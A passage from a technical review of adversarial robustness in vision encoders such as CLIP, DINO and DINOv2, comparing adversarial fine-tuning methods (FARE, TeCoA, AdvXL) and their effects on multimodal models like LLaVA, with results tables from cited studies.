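Distortions can still affect the budget at which an encoder fails, since BYOL's accuracy at 0.25/255 is lower without colour changes, which suggests such an effect. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) note that contrastive training often compares small parts of an image, while an attacker alters the whole image. They therefore add an attacked version of the full image as an extra view. They also warn that robustness from pretraining is easily lost when the task changes, so an encoder might need more than a robust pretraining objective.

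### Crowded features and very wide networks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) links fragility to the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles, which is called superposition. These features interfere with each other, so activating a feature with direction wᵢ also activates one with direction wⱼ in proportion to the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up, much as small slopes add up across pixels.

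*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes experiments on both synthetic and image models. In its toy models, average interference was about twice as high in non-robust networks as in robust ones, and attacked inputs activated many interfering features at once.

If the same mechanism operates in large encoders, it could help explain why encoders trained with very different objectives are all vulnerable to adversarial attacks. CLIP and DINOv2, for example, both have to represent a wide range of visual content in vectors of perhaps a thousand numbers. This explanation is still a conjecture. A difference in interference doesn't by itself show what causes the vulnerability, since adversarial training might reduce interference simply by making a network discard features. Measuring interference in encoders of the same size trained with different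 objectives would test the conjecture more directly.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) examines mathematically whether standard training produces robust networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which approximates the training of very wide networks with a simpler method that is easier to analyse. The paper notes that networks that overfit their training data are often vulnerable, and that there is still little theory about robustness. A network's features hardly change during training in this approximation, so it leaves out how captions, labels or hidden patches shape an encoder.

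## What adversarial training adds to the same encoders

Adversarial training adds a direct penalty for unstable outputs, which the standard losses lack. Applying it to an existing encoder keeps the architecture fixed and starts from the pretrained weights, so any gain in robustness comes from the extra training. Applying it to encoders with different pretraining objectives also shows whether those objectives still affect robustness afterwards.

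### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) uses class labels. It treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for ImageNet and trains the image encoder f on attacked images. If s(k) is the cosine similarity between f(x + δ) and the text vector of class k, the loss for an image of class y is

max −log [ exp s(y) / Σₖ exp s(k) ], over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and minimises

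max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², over the same δ.

Both methods use PGD to find the worst δ during training.

FARE also preserves the features of clean images, because δ = 0 is one of the permitted perturbations. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖. If training moves an image's features by 5% of their length, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. A developer can therefore swap the new encoder into a product without retraining the product's other components.

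TeCoA offers no such protection. Its loss uses only the text vectors of ImageNet's classes, so training may distort the features of anything else. The loss also doesn't depend on the length of the feature vectors, which multimodal models such as LLaVA use.

Both methods require little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training.

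### CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 before and after

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE to all three encoders, using ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. They could apply TeCoA only to CLIP, because DINO and DINOv2 have no text encoder.

In their main test, NIGHTS, the encoder gets a reference image and two alternatives, and has to pick the one that people consider more similar to the reference. It picks the one whose features have the higher cosine similarity to the reference's, so the test needs no trained classifier. The attacker changes the reference image with 100 steps of self-adjusting PGD.

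The table shows how often base-size transformers agreed with people, as a percentage. The last column covers attacks within an ℓ2 distance of 3, a type that none of the encoders had trained against.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | FARE | 90.6 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| CLIP | TeCoA | 91.9 | 79.4 | 77.1 |
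| DINO | None | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| DINO | FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| DINOv2 | None | 85.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | FARE | 88.4 | 70.3 | 65.7 |

FARE raised the robust accuracy of all three encoders at 4/255 from almost zero to between 70% and 72%. The pretraining objective made less difference than the adversarial loss, since CLIP scored 8 points higher with TeCoA instead of FARE. Replacing CLIP's transformer with a ConvNeXt of similar size added 3 points under FARE.

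DINO does lead by about 8 points under the ℓ2 attack. This could come from its objective, but the comparison keeps the adversarial recipe and the attack fixed, not the original training data. DINO learned from ImageNet, the dataset that FARE used, while this CLIP learned from LAION-2B and DINOv2 from its own curated collection.

Scores on clean images also rose, which is unusual for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses fragile features, which capture little of what people notice when they compare images.

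Gradient masking probably does not explain the gains. For a CLIP ConvNeXt trained with FARE, accuracy stayed at 74.3% whether the attack ran for 50 steps or 1,000, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial examples. The reported checks cover only CLIP.

However, NIGHTS is a fairly easy test. It has two possible answers, so always choosing the first image would score about 50% under any attack. On BAPPS, a similar test in which the alternatives are distorted versions of the same small patch, the FARE encoders scored only 18% to 24% at 4/255. Attacks can evidently still shift their features too much for such fine comparisons.

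#### When resisting a feature attack isn't enough

FARE also made encoders more robust in image search. On photographs of Oxford landmarks, a feature attack at 4/255 cut DINO's mean average precision from 36.6 to 1.0, but the FARE version's only from 33.0 to 30.6. CLIP's score fell from 47.2 to 1.0 without FARE and from 37.0 to 29.2 with it. However, this attack pushes features away from their clean values, which is almost exactly what FARE trains an encoder to resist.

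Kowalczuk and colleagues give a reason to be wary of such results. They fine-tuned DINO with DeACL, another method without labels, which uses cosine similarity to keep clean features close to those of the original encoder and attacked features close to the clean ones. They tested it at 8/255 with linear layers on the frozen encoder. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for Pascal VOC, where the measure is segmentation overlap from 0 to 100.

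| Dataset | Original DINO, feature attack | Original DINO, task attack | DeACL, feature attack | DeACL, task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0 | 73 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 3 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 23 |
| Pascal VOC | 6 | 0 | 30 | 2 |

DeACL made DINO resist the feature attack but left it with almost no robustness to attacks on the task. The exception is STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. The training probably reduced how far the features could move overall, but an attacker who knows the classifier needs only a small movement in the right direction.

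FARE may not fail in the same way. The NIGHTS attack targets the encoder's answer, not just the distance its features move, and its budget was half as large. But Croce and colleagues report classification under attack only for CLIP. Training a linear probe on their robust DINO and DINOv2 encoders and attacking it at 4/255 would fill the most important gap in this comparison.

### What CLIP gains and loses

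Adversarial training improves CLIP's robustness less on classification than on NIGHTS, and it lowers clean accuracy more. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, of Croce and colleagues' base-size CLIP. The attack combines the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

| Adversarial training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
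| None | 70.1 | 0.0 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 61.2 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| TeCoA | 64.0 | 31.9 | 51.5 | 26.4 |

Even 20% is far more than ordinary CLIP keeps at a quarter of this budget. TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it used. On the other datasets it is still slightly more robust, but it loses 20 points of clean accuracy, while FARE loses 15.

FARE's advantage is clearer inside a multimodal model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the large CLIP encoder in LLaVA and changed nothing else. The clean captioning score on COCO fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE and to 88.3 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 40.9 with FARE and 35.3 with TeCoA, compared with 3.1 for ordinary CLIP.

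When trained at 2/255 instead, FARE keeps a clean score of 109.9 but scores only 31.0 under attack at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues found that LLaVA fully resisted attempts to make it write a chosen text only with encoders trained at 4/255. Malik and colleagues report that such attacks largely succeed again on the FARE version when the attack strength is 8/255.

### A yardstick from ImageNet classifiers

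Adversarial training can achieve more than it does in two passes through ImageNet. Liu and colleagues trained whole classifiers on ImageNet images attacked with three steps of PGD at 4/255. Their best model, a large Swin transformer (Swin-L), has 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack at the same budget. No encoder with standard training comes close to that robust accuracy without a special procedure at test time.

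Even with the same adversarial method and images, accuracy under attack depends heavily on architecture. It is 34.1% for ResNet-50, 49.7% for the base-size vision transformer, 56.8% for ConvNeXt-B and 57.3% for Swin-B. Training details also matter, as adding mixup to a small Swin model raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.7% to 54.9%.

Liu and colleagues also removed high frequencies from images and checked how much detail each model needed to classify them. The adversarially trained models reached most of their accuracy with only the lower frequencies, while the ordinary ones needed more fine detail. This fits the idea that reliance on fine detail contributes to the fragility of encoders such as MAE, although adversarial training changes much else.

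### Does the starting objective matter?

Adversarial training can start from random weights or from an encoder with standard pretraining. Liu and colleagues compared several starting points while keeping the other settings the same. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,000 images, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Architecture | Starting weights | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6 | 57.3 |
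| Swin-B | Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 77.5 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM (masked images) | 77.2 | 55.9 |
| Base transformer | Random | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| Base transformer | CLIP | 69.0 | 42.8 |

For Swin-B, the starting point hardly changed the result. SimMIM's 1.4-point deficit is too small to mean much with 1,000 images. Supervised pretraining did speed up training, but the SimMIM model gained robustness only about as fast as the model that started from random weights.

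Starting from CLIP lowered robustness by 7 points, probably more than chance would explain. Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training has to rebuild CLIP's image encoder because it depends on the text encoder it was trained with. The clean accuracy of 69.0% also suggests that much of the original training was lost.

The training settings may instead explain the result, because Liu and colleagues had chosen them for a small Swin model that started from random weights. A lower learning rate might have preserved more of what CLIP had learned. They also tried CLIP only in the base transformer and SimMIM only in Swin-B, so the ablation doesn't show which objective is the better starting point.

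#### Fine-tuning on smaller datasets

The starting weights matter much more when training has less data or changes fewer weights. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned two architectures on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs. They started from an ordinary ImageNet model, an ordinary CLIP model or an adversarially trained ImageNet model, and tested the fine-tuned models with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

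When they started from an ordinary model, the methods that update only a small share of the weights all stayed below 20% on Caltech-256. Training only a linear layer gave less than 5% on both datasets, even though that layer learned from attacked images. The frozen features of these encoders evidently don't contain enough robust information for a linear layer to use. Rando and colleagues likewise failed to protect a frozen DINO encoder with a better classifier.

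Despite its larger training set, CLIP was no more robust after fine-tuning than the ordinary ImageNet model, and far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Hua and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller robust encoder over a larger ordinary one for developers who need a robust classifier on a small dataset.

A robust encoder can stay robust on a new task without further adversarial training. On Caltech-256, an ordinary linear probe was at least 20 points more accurate under attack than the methods that changed the encoder, apparently because those methods damaged the robust features while adapting them. On CIFAR-10, whose images differ more from ImageNet's, linear probing had no clear advantage and was less accurate on clean images.

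Full fine-tuning worked best when starting from an ordinary encoder, which helps reconcile these results with Liu and colleagues' Swin-B experiment. They updated all the weights and trained on all of ImageNet, so the model had both the flexibility and the data to replace fragile features.

### Which robust encoders work in multimodal models?

An encoder can classify ImageNet images robustly and still be of little use to a language model, so Malik and colleagues devised a quick test to run before building a multimodal model. They train a linear map that turns a robust encoder's features into CLIP-like ones, use CLIP's text encoder for zero-shot classification, and attack the resulting classifier with perturbations of up to 1/255. Encoders from the AdvXL project, which Wang and colleagues adversarially trained on web images with captions, did well, while those adversarially trained on ImageNet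 alone did much worse.

The same pattern appeared in complete LLaVA models. The table shows average captioning scores (CIDEr) on two datasets and average accuracy (%) on four sets of questions. The attack is the researchers' stronger version of self-adjusting PGD, with a budget of 8/255. AdvXL-H, unlike AdvXLCLIP-L, had a final round of adversarial training on ImageNet labels.

| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
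|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, large, with FARE | ImageNet, no labels | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Base transformer | ImageNet labels | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | Web captions, then ImageNet labels | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the large CLIP encoder and was also trained with a CLIP-style objective. Its captioning score under attack is more than three times that of the FARE version, and it loses less on clean images. So although CLIP is fragile, training an encoder to match images to captions can make it much more robust when the training images include attacked ones.

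Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images and text matters more than scale alone. Their best support is that AdvXLCLIP-L beats the larger AdvXL-H, whose last training stage used only class labels. The base transformer's poor result is weaker evidence, because that model was smaller and learned from far fewer images. A fair test would need an encoder adversarially trained at the same scale but without text, such as a DINOv2 trained on attacked images from the start.

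#### Training the language model against attacks

Adversarially training the parts around a fragile encoder can't make up for its weakness. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model on attacked images but used ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Under the strong attack, the model scored zero on both captioning and question answering.

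The same training helped when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Under attack, question-answering accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2% and the captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5. On clean images, they fell by 2.5 and 4 points, respectively. Also updating the encoder lowered the captioning score under attack to 35.1, so this stage apparently damaged robust features that the longer pretraining had built.

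### Current results and what they cost

Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% with AdvXL, which still appears to be the highest published accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. Liu and colleagues' Swin and ConvNeXt models score lower but remain influential. Reznik and colleagues counted four of them, and three other models built on their weights, among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025.

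Robust models still make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary models do. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel examined average 73.1% clean accuracy, 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same architecture. For some architectures, the ordinary models used an older training recipe, so the real gap may be larger. The ten most robust models average 77.9%. A robust model rarely matched its ordinary counterpart, and the best margin on ImageNet was 0.4 points.

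The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of attack steps. Each training update needs about four passes through the network with three PGD steps and about eleven with ten, instead of one without an attack. FARE needs little computation because it trains for only two epochs on ImageNet, but its 20.0% accuracy at 4/255 is less than half of what the base transformer reached in Liu and colleagues' longer training.

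Adversarial training also protects less against kinds of changes it didn't include. On NIGHTS, the large CLIP encoder with FARE was 65.4% accurate under attacks at 4/255 but 52.2% accurate under the ℓ2 attack, barely better than guessing. With an ℓ2 limit of 3, an attacker can change every pixel value by about 2/255 or make larger changes to a small part of the image.

Training against larger attacks can lower accuracy under smaller ones. A ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 had 41.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 46.7% for one trained at 4/255, although the first was more robust at 8/255. The models came from different projects and differ in design, so the training budget may not explain the whole gap.

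Adversarial training has a mixed effect on accuracy under natural changes in the images. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L was more accurate than the ordinary version on artistic pictures of objects, at 59.4% against 53.5%. It was much less accurate, at 14.1% against 41.3%, on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 tends to get wrong.
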